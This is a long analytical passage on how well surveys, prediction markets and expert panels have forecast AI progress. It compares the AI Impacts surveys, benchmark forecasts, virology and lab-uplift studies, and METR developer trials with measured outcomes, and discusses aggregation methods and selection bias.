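*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a similar survey from 2019, which went to 2,652 authors. Its organisers reworded many of the questions, as AI Impacts notes in *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), so its results are not directly comparable with those of the AI Impacts surveys. AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in 2024. In October 2025 Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the results were "coming soon".

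### From three answers to one date

For each task, a respondent gives three pairs of a time and a probability, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 15 and 90% within 40. The analysts then find the gamma distribution that comes closest to these three points. In a gamma distribution, the probability that the task is feasible within *t* years is

F(*t*) = [1 / (Γ(*k*) *θ*ᵏ)] ∫₀ᵗ *x*ᵏ⁻¹ e^(−*x*/*θ*) d*x*,

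where *k* sets the shape of the curve, *θ* stretches it over a shorter or longer period, and Γ(*k*)*θ*ᵏ makes the total probability equal 1. The combined forecast is the average of all *N* curves,

F̄(*t*) = (1/*N*) Σⱼ Fⱼ(*t*),

and the date that AI Impacts reports is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

That date may be far from any respondent's own estimate. Suppose one person's curve reaches 50% after 10 years and another's after 100, and both curves have the simplest gamma shape (*k* = 1). The average curve then reaches 50% after about 26 years.

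Respondents who think a task will never be feasible also make the combined estimate later. AI Impacts records "never" as 100 million years. If a fifth of the respondents say "never", the average probability among the others must reach 62.5% before the combined curve reaches 50%.

The choice of the gamma distribution seems to matter little. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reports that more flexible distributions barely changed the combined curve. Using the median of the individual curves instead of the mean changed it a lot, but the analyst had very low confidence that this was an improvement.

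The method also cannot show that a task is already feasible, because a gamma curve always starts at 0% on the day of the survey. AI Impacts kept all of the 2016 tasks in its later surveys, including any that AI could already do. A predicted date a few years ahead is therefore weak evidence that AI could not yet do the task at the time of the survey.

### Framing effects

AI Impacts asks about dates in two ways. Half of the respondents are given fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimate how many years it will take to reach each one. The other half are given fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and estimate the probability that AI will be able to do the task within each. Someone with a settled view should give answers that fit the same probability curve in either format.

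The two framings produce considerably different answers. One question asks about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023, respondents given fixed probabilities put an even chance of this at 17 years away, while those given fixed periods put it at 34. AI Impacts does not know which framing is more accurate, so it weights them equally to get the reported date of 2047.

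A change from tasks to occupations has an even larger effect. Some respondents instead say when "full automation of labor" will be feasible, meaning that machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should nearly coincide. These are the years in which the combined forecasts reach 50%:

| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Difference |
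|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to one of the two questions, so the 69-year gap doesn't mean that any individual gave inconsistent answers. But chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, since one question received 1,714 answers in 2023 and the other received 774.

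Grace and colleagues do not know the cause but suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The question about occupations follows others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may make people more cautious. Some people may also not think of physical work until they read about occupations, or may estimate when employers will adopt the machines despite the instruction to consider only feasibility.

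These effects make any single median hard to interpret. In the 2023 survey alone, the estimated year for a 50% chance of AI doing all human work is 2040, 2057 or 2116, depending on the wording. The figure of 2047 averages two conflicting sets of answers to one of two questions whose results also conflict, so it does not mean the researchers agreed on a date.

Changes between surveys are more informative because the wording stays the same. The date by which respondents expected AI to be able to do all tasks moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after ChatGPT appeared. The 2023 survey drew on more venues, but this probably does not explain the shift, since authors from the original two conferences gave almost the same date as the others.

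Other points on the curve may matter more to a planner than the 50% date. The 2023 respondents gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2027. A school system that needs ten years to change its curriculum might reasonably give more weight to that figure than to the 50% date.

### The share of human tasks AI can do

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked how much of all human work AI could do. They received 164 complete responses from people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018. The median respondent thought it was feasible to automate 21.5% of human tasks at the time, and expected the share to reach 40% in five years and 60% in ten.

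The five-year forecast was for 2023, but nobody can say whether it was right, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues defined human tasks as all unique tasks that people are paid to do, and no agreed list of these exists. The share of tasks AI can do also depends on how finely the list divides the work. If AI can do 40 of the 100 tasks on a list, and someone splits ten of those 40 into five smaller tasks each, AI can then do 80 of 140 tasks, or 57%, with no change in the technology.

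The survey also did not weight tasks, so one that occupies millions of people all day counts as much as one that a few specialists do once a year. The respondents' estimate for 2018 was as impossible to check as their forecasts, so it was not a reliable starting point.

Researchers could avoid some of these problems in a new survey by choosing the list of tasks in advance. For example, they could draw 400 tasks at random from the 19,000 in O*NET and test AI on each, which would give the share it can do to within about five percentage points. This would be expensive but possible for desk work, while many physical tasks would first require building a robot.

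Using existing tests as a substitute would be a mistake. Mertens and colleagues found a 60% success rate, which happens to match the forecast for 2028, but only on text-based tasks that GPT-4 had judged suitable, not on all paid tasks.

The answers in the 2018 survey were also slightly inconsistent. If the share of tasks AI can do rises steadily from 40% after five years to 60% after ten, it reaches 50% after seven and a half years. But when Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked for a date, the median estimate for when AI would have an even chance of doing 50% of tasks was ten years. The median was 25 years for 90% of tasks and 50 years for 99%.

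The percentages are still useful as a record of opinion. They show that people at AI conferences in 2018 expected the share of tasks AI could do to nearly triple within a decade.

### How the task forecasts turned out

Forecasts for single tasks are easier to check. This table gives the year by which researchers expected a 50% chance that AI could do each task. An entry of "by 2033" means the combined forecast fell within ten years of the survey.

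| Task | 2016 forecast | 2023 forecast | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | Not asked | 2050 | Done, 24 years early |
| Routinely find and prove theorems worthy of top journals | 2059 | 2045 | Proofs came early, but choosing the theorems remains untested |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | By 2033 | Done, about 25 years before the 2016 date |
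| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | By 2033 | Done, about three years before the 2016 date |
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting program | 2024 | By 2033 | Done, before the 2016 date |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee | 2022 | By 2033 | Late by the 2016 forecast |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | 2024 | By 2033 | Late by the 2016 forecast |
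| Install the electrical wiring in a new house | Not asked | 2040 | Not yet due |
| Write a novel good enough to be a bestseller | 2049 | By 2033 | No agreed test |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | By 2033 | No agreed test |

The largest errors were in mathematics. The hardest task in the 2023 survey was to take a list of long-standing open problems and solve one without further human input. Bloom's benchmark of Erdős conjectures is close to a literal version of this task, and GPT-6 Astra resolved several of the conjectures. An OpenAI system had already disproved the unit distance conjecture, which dates from 1946.

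The forecast for publishable theorems is harder to judge. AI has produced publishable proofs, but the task also requires it to come up with the theorems. People posed all of the problems above, so solving them does not show that AI can find questions worth answering.

The Putnam contest, whose problems have known solutions, has a clear human standard. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, in which the best human score was 90.

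ChatGPT's release barely changed the researchers' views on mathematics. Among those given fixed probabilities, the typical date for publishable theorems moved by only about a month between 2022 and 2023, with an uncertainty of about seven years in either direction. The date for a bestselling novel moved six years earlier. In the journal version of the 2023 study, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025) note that respondents expected AI to produce a bestselling novel 20 years before publishable theorems.

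The early successes in writing and programming were smaller surprises. ChatGPT could write school essays and simple programs in late 2022, a few years earlier than the 2016 forecasts for both. According to a reader's comment on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the 2022 survey did worse on such tasks, placing several about five years away that ChatGPT could do within months. The commenter concluded that the 2016 researchers had probably done "okay" only by luck.

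Physical tasks have mostly shown the opposite pattern. Gobano's towel-folding machine is slower than a person and handles only white towels, whereas a shop employee folds many kinds of clothes. The LEGO task requires a general-purpose robot that can build any set, and Rivière and Denain found in 2026 that most robotic assembly was still confined to laboratories.

The forecast for wiring a house has 14 years left to run. No robot had connected all the cables inside a desktop computer when Rivière and Denain reviewed the evidence, and a house is much less predictable. Yet the researchers surveyed in 2023 got the order of tasks wrong, expecting a robot to wire a house five years before AI produced publishable theorems and ten years before it solved a famous open problem.

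It is hard to decide what would count as success at the last two tasks in the table. A novel's sales depend on its publisher, publicity and author's name, so an AI novel's sales might not reflect its quality. An AI system called Libratus had beaten professional poker players by 2017, but only in two-player games, and winning a large tournament takes luck as well as skill.

One way to handle such questions is to have a panel of experts decide the outcome later. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asked members to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI most closely matched a "rapid" progress scenario. The average answer was 23%. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported this figure as a probability and corrected the wording after criticism. A predicted share can differ greatly from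 a probability, because someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose the scenario would see no chance of a majority choosing it.

If the median dates are well calibrated, about half of the tasks should become feasible before their date and half after it, so a few early or late results do not prove that the forecasts are bad. In 2016 researchers gave 20 of the 32 tasks at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026. A fair assessment would need to determine whether AI can do each task, including those that nobody has tried to automate.

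Even a complete score would provide less evidence than the number of tasks suggests, because one advance can settle many forecasts at once. With large language models, AI became able to write essays, write simple programs and answer factual questions at about the same time. A forecaster would look right or wrong on all three depending on whether they foresaw that single development.

The errors also have no simple correction. Researchers in 2016 were too optimistic about laundry by at least four years and too pessimistic about the Putnam contest by about 25 years, so moving every date earlier would improve the forecasts for mathematics but worsen those for household robots.

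### Whether AI researchers are the right forecasters

Grace sees little reason to think the surveys' forecasts are highly reliable, but she defends the surveys by arguing that governments cannot avoid guessing about the future. A decision to regulate a technology, or to leave it alone, already depends on a guess. She thinks it is better to record the guesses of many informed people than to rely on the unstated assumptions of whoever makes the decision.

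The surveys limit bias in who responds fairly well. Their invitations describe the topic only vaguely, which makes it harder for people with strong views to self-select. In 2023, 95% of respondents finished the survey. AI Impacts also compared samples of people who did and did not respond. Researchers who worked in industry or had at least 1,000 citations were less likely to take part, but citation counts had no significant effect on the dates people gave.

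A large survey also shows how much researchers disagree, which a statement from one prominent scientist cannot. In 2016, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia gave a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence would arrive within 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America gave the same chance for 74 years. In 2023, respondents from Asia still expected it 11 years earlier than everyone else. Nobody has shown that either group knows more about AI, so a date that combines their answers depends partly on how many people from each group attend the conferences.

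These forecasts may also be somewhat accurate. Grace and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that progress in areas like computer hardware and solar energy has been quite regular over long periods, even though individual breakthroughs are hard to predict. AI performance has shown similar trends, which AI researchers are well placed to notice. Averaging many forecasts also tends to cancel out individual errors.

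Critics reply that knowing how to build AI is a different skill from predicting its progress. Grace and colleagues themselves cite a long-term study in which political experts predicted events less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation did. AI researchers rarely make forecasts that anyone scores, so they have little chance to learn from their mistakes. Most also work in one branch of AI, and a specialist in language models may know no more about folding clothes than other scientists do. The framing effects support the critics, because people with well-founded estimates should not double them when the question is worded differently.

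The mathematics results suggest that technical expertise did not help much on the tasks closest to the respondents' own work. In 2023 AI Impacts asked which occupations would be among the last to become fully automatable. The most common answers fell under "computer and mathematical" work, the category to which many respondents belong. They may have overrated their own profession, and they may also know the difficult parts of their own jobs but overlook the difficult parts of other people's, much as the OECD's experts gave higher ratings to tasks with short descriptions.

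Other groups have given earlier dates. In a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh, two groups of AI and robotics experts gave medians of 2061 and 2065 for a similar question about human-level AI, while readers of a news article about poker gave 2039. On Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts, the median date for general AI was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 by 2025. These questions define the goal differently, and it has not been reached under any of the definitions, so an earlier date is not evidence of better judgement.

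Finding out which researchers forecast well would be more useful. Gruetzemacher and colleagues included four short-term questions for this purpose, such as whether highly automated cars would be available by the end of 2019. These work like the seed questions in Cooke's classical model. The AI Impacts surveys could provide a similar test as their forecasts come due, but each person in the 2023 survey was asked about only four tasks, so a good individual score could easily be luck.

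## Forecasts compared with tests that were later run

A forecast is easiest to score when it is about a defined result on a fixed date, such as the best score on a named test. Several groups have collected such forecasts since 2021. Most are about how well AI will do on computer-based tasks, and a few are about what happens when people use AI at work.

### Benchmark scores

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI performance on four benchmarks. The forecasting platform Hypermind recruited the forecasters, and each question had a $5,000 prize pool. Two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, became standard tests of language models. MATH is a set of competition math problems, and MMLU has multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams.

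For June 2022, the forecasters predicted top scores of 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU, but the best models scored 50.3% and 67.5%. They had not expected the MATH score to pass 50% until 2025, and even that forecast had surprised Steinhardt, because the best score in 2021 was about 7%. Progress was slower than predicted on another benchmark, which measures how well vision systems resist images altered to deceive them.

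The next forecasts were much better. In July 2022 Steinhardt published probability distributions for the best scores in June 2023. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of its distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. A comment on *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* gives the median MMLU forecast on Metaculus as 83%, compared with GPT-4's score of 86.4%.

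The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, between June and October 2022. According to its summary, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants included experts in relevant fields and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in earlier contests. Most of the tournament took place after the 50.3% result on MATH, so participants could have known how inaccurate the earlier forecasts had been.

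They still expected too little. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to four results that later occurred:

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
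| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts forecast all four results better than the superforecasters did, giving each one two to four times the probability. If the results were independent, multiplying the probabilities would make the experts' figure for the whole combination about 65 times as high. But better language models led to all four results, so together they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

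A survey for 2025 had far better results. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected forecasts from 421 people, mostly through its newsletter and social media. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares them with what happened:

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
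| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

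Some participants also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of those ranges contained it, but for revenue only 58% did.

Half of these forecasters expected machines to surpass human workers at every task by 2030, so they were more optimistic about AI than most researchers. They still underestimated the Cybench score by 20 points. Several had reasoned that AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking. This was sensible to consider, because only reported scores count, but it means the forecasts reflected expectations about company behaviour as well as AI ability.

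Timing also affected the median forecast for FrontierMath. While the survey was open, OpenAI's o3 raised the best reported score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was well below the eventual result before that announcement and somewhat above it afterwards.

### The expert panel's first results

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of invited experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The panel avoids some of the problems of a self-selected sample. Few of its questions have come due, but AI results have already passed the forecasts on several of the others.

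Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, almost five years early. Forecasts varied widely, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

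This miss is less dramatic than it looks. According to a reader's comment on the report, the test had 15 problems, so GPT-5.2's score of 33% means it solved five. A model that solves five of 15 could have a true success rate from about 15% to 58%. The commenter adds that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 therefore added two problems to those that some model could already solve.

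In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, publishes this measure and calls it a time horizon. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed.

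METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If the 80% horizon has grown at that pace since May, it will reach nearly 14 hours by the end of December, about four times the median forecasts.

Forecasters who follow AI closely have made similar errors, and correcting for one year's error can easily lead to the opposite error the next year. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, overestimated most of the 2025 benchmark scores. Cotra published forecasts for 2026 that January, and the one for METR's time horizon already looked too low by early March, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*.

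### A solved problem that may not count

The panel's question about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes, shows how a forecast can score well for the wrong reason. In August and September 2025, 277 experts estimated the chance that AI would solve one of them or substantially help to solve one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives median estimates of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts said at least 50%, and another quarter said 10% or less.

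Some sceptics argued that language models could apply known techniques but lacked the creativity for such work. One expert cited the institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about these problems. In November 2026 a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, which was one of them.

The forecast for 2027 will probably still be a good one, because a solution counts only once the Clay Institute recognises it, which requires at least two years to pass after publication. The superforecaster Dan Mayland noticed this and put the chance for 2027 at 2%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he gives 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median, partly because Google DeepMind's chief executive had said that a solution might be close.

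The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", so lower is better. If the 2027 question resolves as "no", Mayland's 2% will score 0.0004. Someone who said 90% without reading the rules will score 0.81, even if they correctly foresaw that AI would solve such a problem by 2027. Assessors who want to know who understood AI's abilities should therefore look at the reasons for a forecast as well as its score.

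Metaculus' *When will AI solve a millennium problem* sets other conditions. The AI must work independently, and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the result. The median forecast among its 17 forecasters was December 2035, and the middle half of the probability ran from before 2030 to August 2045. The Riemann proof counts only if it meets both conditions.

### Virology on paper and in the laboratory

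The contrast between a test score and practical help is clearest in virology. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about fixing problems with laboratory experiments. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on this test. Most expected this to happen after 2030.

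The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had reached the performance the survey asked about by April 2025, in the months after the survey. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 answered 43.8% of the virology questions correctly, while individual virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

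The forecasters may have misjudged people as well as AI. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* says that the comparison with teams of virologists was run after the survey, because of its findings. Respondents therefore had to guess how well an expert team would do on a difficult new test before guessing when AI would match it. A respondent who expected a team to score 80% could have been right about AI's progress and still have given a date years too late.

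Forecasts erred in the opposite direction for a laboratory trial in 2025. Active Site, a non-profit organisation, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. It gave a randomly chosen group access to language models as well as the internet. It had removed the biological safeguards from some of those models.

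Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, asked 77 people to predict the share of novices who would complete all three tasks:

| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters, median | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists, median | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents, median | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

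The 30 biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. The actual percentages imply that about five people succeeded without AI and four with it. These numbers are too small to rule out a small benefit from AI. But the 5.2% success rate in the AI group of about 77 people is compatible with a true rate of only 2% to 13%, so the overall median forecast of 27% was clearly too high.

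These results are consistent with each other. In the virology test, the model answers a problem that someone else has already described in words. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it to the model accurately and then carry out the advice by hand. An expert who judged AI's usefulness in the laboratory from its knowledge of virology would have left out those steps.

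After learning the results, the respondents predicted that the success rate with AI would be only 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Given how quickly other AI capabilities have advanced, they may have relied too heavily on that single trial of 2025 models.

### Paid remote work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on freelance projects that people had already completed for pay, in fields such as design, architecture and video production. In the results published in October 2025, human evaluators judged the best agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's on 2.5% of the projects.

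In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. In the same table, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%.

No expert panel seems to have published a forecast of this rise, but traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, bet on the best score by the end of 2026. In an undated snapshot of Manifold's *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score by Dec 31, 2026?*, these were the implied probabilities:

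| Best score | Probability |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | 6% |
| 10–20% | 20% |
| 20–30% | 24% |
| 30–40% | 18% |
| 40–50% | 11% |
| 50% or more | 22% |

The traders' median forecast was about 30%, and they gave roughly a one-in-three chance of a score of 40% or more. A result of 41.3% would be above the median but not very surprising. The forecast would look too optimistic if judged by the two models that scored 21%, so whether it looks too high or too low depends on a single product release.

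This is weak evidence about forecasting skill, since the market was small and the result depends heavily on which date's prices are used. The market also has not settled. It counts only results published by the index's creators, and the AI's computing costs must not exceed what a person would be paid for the same work.

Even so, a sixteenfold rise in 13 months shows how quickly a rating can become outdated. In October 2025 an expert could have cited a direct measurement that AI failed at almost all freelance projects, but the claim would have been badly wrong a year later.

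### Software developers

METR's trial of early 2025 is the best-known case in which experts expected AI to help and it did not. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. The developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the Claude models of the time.

The forecasts and the result are easiest to compare for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI:

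| Source of the estimate | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists, before the trial | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts, before the trial | 62 |
| The developers, before the trial | 76 |
| The developers, after the trial | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The 95% confidence interval for the measured slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain, but the predicted savings are far outside that range. The developers' estimate after the trial is especially troubling for anyone who relies on workers' judgements, because they had just done the tasks, some with AI and some without, and still believed AI had saved them time. Exposure studies that estimate whether AI would halve the time for a task depend on the same kind of judgement, usually from people who have not tried doing the task with AI.

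The trial covered a narrow situation. The developers knew their own code in detail, which left less for AI to add, and their projects had high quality standards. A beginner writing a small program from scratch might have gained a great deal.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI than on tasks without it, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out AI having no effect.

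METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit of AI. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. The tasks on which AI helped most were therefore the most likely to be missing. METR concluded that by early 2026 AI was probably speeding developers up, but that the experiment could no longer measure how much, and it set out to change the design.

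The experts who predicted a large saving may therefore have been wrong mainly about when it would happen. A randomised trial would normally settle the question, but this trial became harder to run as the tools became more useful.

### Radiologists and self-driving cars

Earlier predictions about whole occupations often overestimated AI. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the prediction as missed.

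Hinton's statement combined a claim about reading images with a conclusion about the radiology profession. Hospitals still needed radiologists in 2021, so the conclusion was wrong. It is harder to say whether AI read images better than radiologists by then, because that depends on the type of scan and on whether the system had to detect one disease or notice anything unusual. Radiologists also advise other doctors and perform procedures, which a system that only reads scans can't do.

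John Zimmer, then president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted in 2016 that autonomous cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute estimates that they provided 0.27% of all ride-hailing trips in the United States in the last quarter of 2024. Zimmer had a commercial interest in autonomous cars, so his prediction should not be taken as typical of experts.

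The median expert on the LEAP panel expected 7.3% of US ride-hailing trips to be autonomous in 2027, while Mayland predicted 2.2%. The share was 0.27% in 2024, so it would have to triple every year to reach the experts' figure and double every year to reach Mayland's. Mayland attributed the difference to regulation and the need to expand city by city, which experts may have underrated.

### Scores, practical ability and effects on work

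In these cases, people most often underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated how much AI would help someone do a job. A plausible reason is that a high benchmark score requires only one system to do well under test conditions, while saving working time requires ordinary users to choose suitable tasks, explain them, check the results and fix the mistakes.

Companies also work directly on popular benchmarks, whereas few people are paid to raise the success rate of novices in a virology laboratory. Some forecasters in the AI Digest survey cited companies' work on benchmarks as a reason to expect rapid progress on SWE-bench Verified, although they slightly overestimated that progress.

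Revenue is an exception, because even an unusually optimistic group of forecasters expected only about half the actual figure for 2025. The survey used an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that a newer one would have raised a typical forecast only to about $19 billion. High revenue is compatible with the METR result, since customers may buy AI because it saves them time, because they expect it to, or because they like using it.

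Forecast errors also differ by type of task. The largest underestimates were in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Forecasts about the physical world have tended to be too high, as they were for laundry in the AI Impacts surveys. Participants in the 2022 tournament also overestimated progress in technology outside AI. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

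This pattern is not a sound basis for a correction factor. The laboratory trial and METR's first trial both used models from the first half or middle of 2025, and a few months of progress could have changed either result. There are also very few randomised trials, compared with dozens of benchmark forecasts.

### Specialists and skilled forecasters

No group of forecasters has been consistently better. These are the cases in which researchers compared specialists with skilled forecasters on the same question:

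| Question | Specialists | Skilled forecasters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four AI results in the 2022 tournament, average probability | 24.6% | 9.7% | All four occurred |
| Matching the best team on the virology test | Mostly after 2030 | Mostly after 2030 | By April 2025 |
| Novices with AI completing the laboratory tasks | 40% (virologists) | 16% | 5.2% |
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by May |

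A difference in caution could explain the first and third rows more simply than the idea that specialists are better at forecasting test scores and skilled forecasters at forecasting effects. When the two groups in LEAP disagree, the superforecasters usually expect less progress. A group that tends to expect less will look skilled when little happens and unskilled when a lot does. To separate skill from caution, researchers would need many questions with outcomes of both kinds.

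The full set of 38 resolved questions from the 2022 tournament covers subjects such as energy and weapons as well as AI. Superforecasters and experts working in their own field were almost equally accurate on these questions. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Members of the public, who are not included in that comparison, did far worse.

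Combining forecasts helped much more than choosing the right group. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which is more than five times the gap between the groups. This supports the general advice to ask several people, whoever they are.

Specialist knowledge can mislead forecasters. The virologists expected 30% of novices to succeed without AI, more than four times the actual rate. Perhaps the tasks had become so routine for the virologists that they had forgotten how hard it was to learn them, but the result is noisy because there were only 17 virologists. In METR's trial, the economists and the machine-learning experts made almost identical errors, and the developers, who knew the work best, made smaller ones.

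In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did not beat an algorithm that extended the current trend, and their combined forecasts did not clearly beat it either. When a benchmark has a few years of scores, an assessor should therefore start from the trend and ask experts only why it might change.

AI systems may soon replace some of the forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville, a forecaster who had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, writes that they are now close. The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI agents had probably matched skilled forecasters on its own benchmark. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for combining human and AI forecasts, though Good Judgment sells the services of superforecasters and has an interest in the answer.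 The institute's benchmark, too, can include only questions that someone can resolve.

### Which forecasts get a score

All of these comparisons share a selection problem, because a forecast can be scored only if someone measures the result. Researchers build tests for tasks that they expect AI to attempt, that are cheap to test and that have answers they can mark. Mathematics and programming meet all three conditions, but helping a patient into or out of a wheelchair, as a nurse does, meets none of them well, and the record contains no forecast of that task with a measured outcome.

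A benchmark also gives companies a reason to improve their scores on it. Fast progress on benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of how fast AI improves at tasks that nobody measures.

Early reviews of forecasts about dates are also biased, because the tasks solved early are counted first. Suppose that forecasters give 100 tasks a median date ten years away, that they are perfectly calibrated, and that each unsolved task has the same chance of being solved every year. After three years, AI will have solved about 19 of the tasks, all before the median date. Anyone who reviewed the solved tasks at that point would conclude that the forecasters had been too pessimistic every time. No one can identify the forecasts that were too optimistic until the ten years are up.

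The virology study covered 13 possible AI capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI had definitely reached one and probably reached another soon after the survey. It was too early to tell whether forecasters had expected too much of AI on the other 11. The MATH and MMLU forecasts are better evidence that forecasters underestimated AI, because they predicted scores on a fixed date and so could have proved too high or too low.

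Short-term questions are also scored first. By mid-2025, only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes, and the next large group will not resolve until 2030. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined questions commissioned in 2019 with horizons ranging from six months to more than six years. Four years later, 69 of the 111 had a clear answer. Experts who are accurate over one year may not be accurate over ten, and most decisions about education depend on the longer period.

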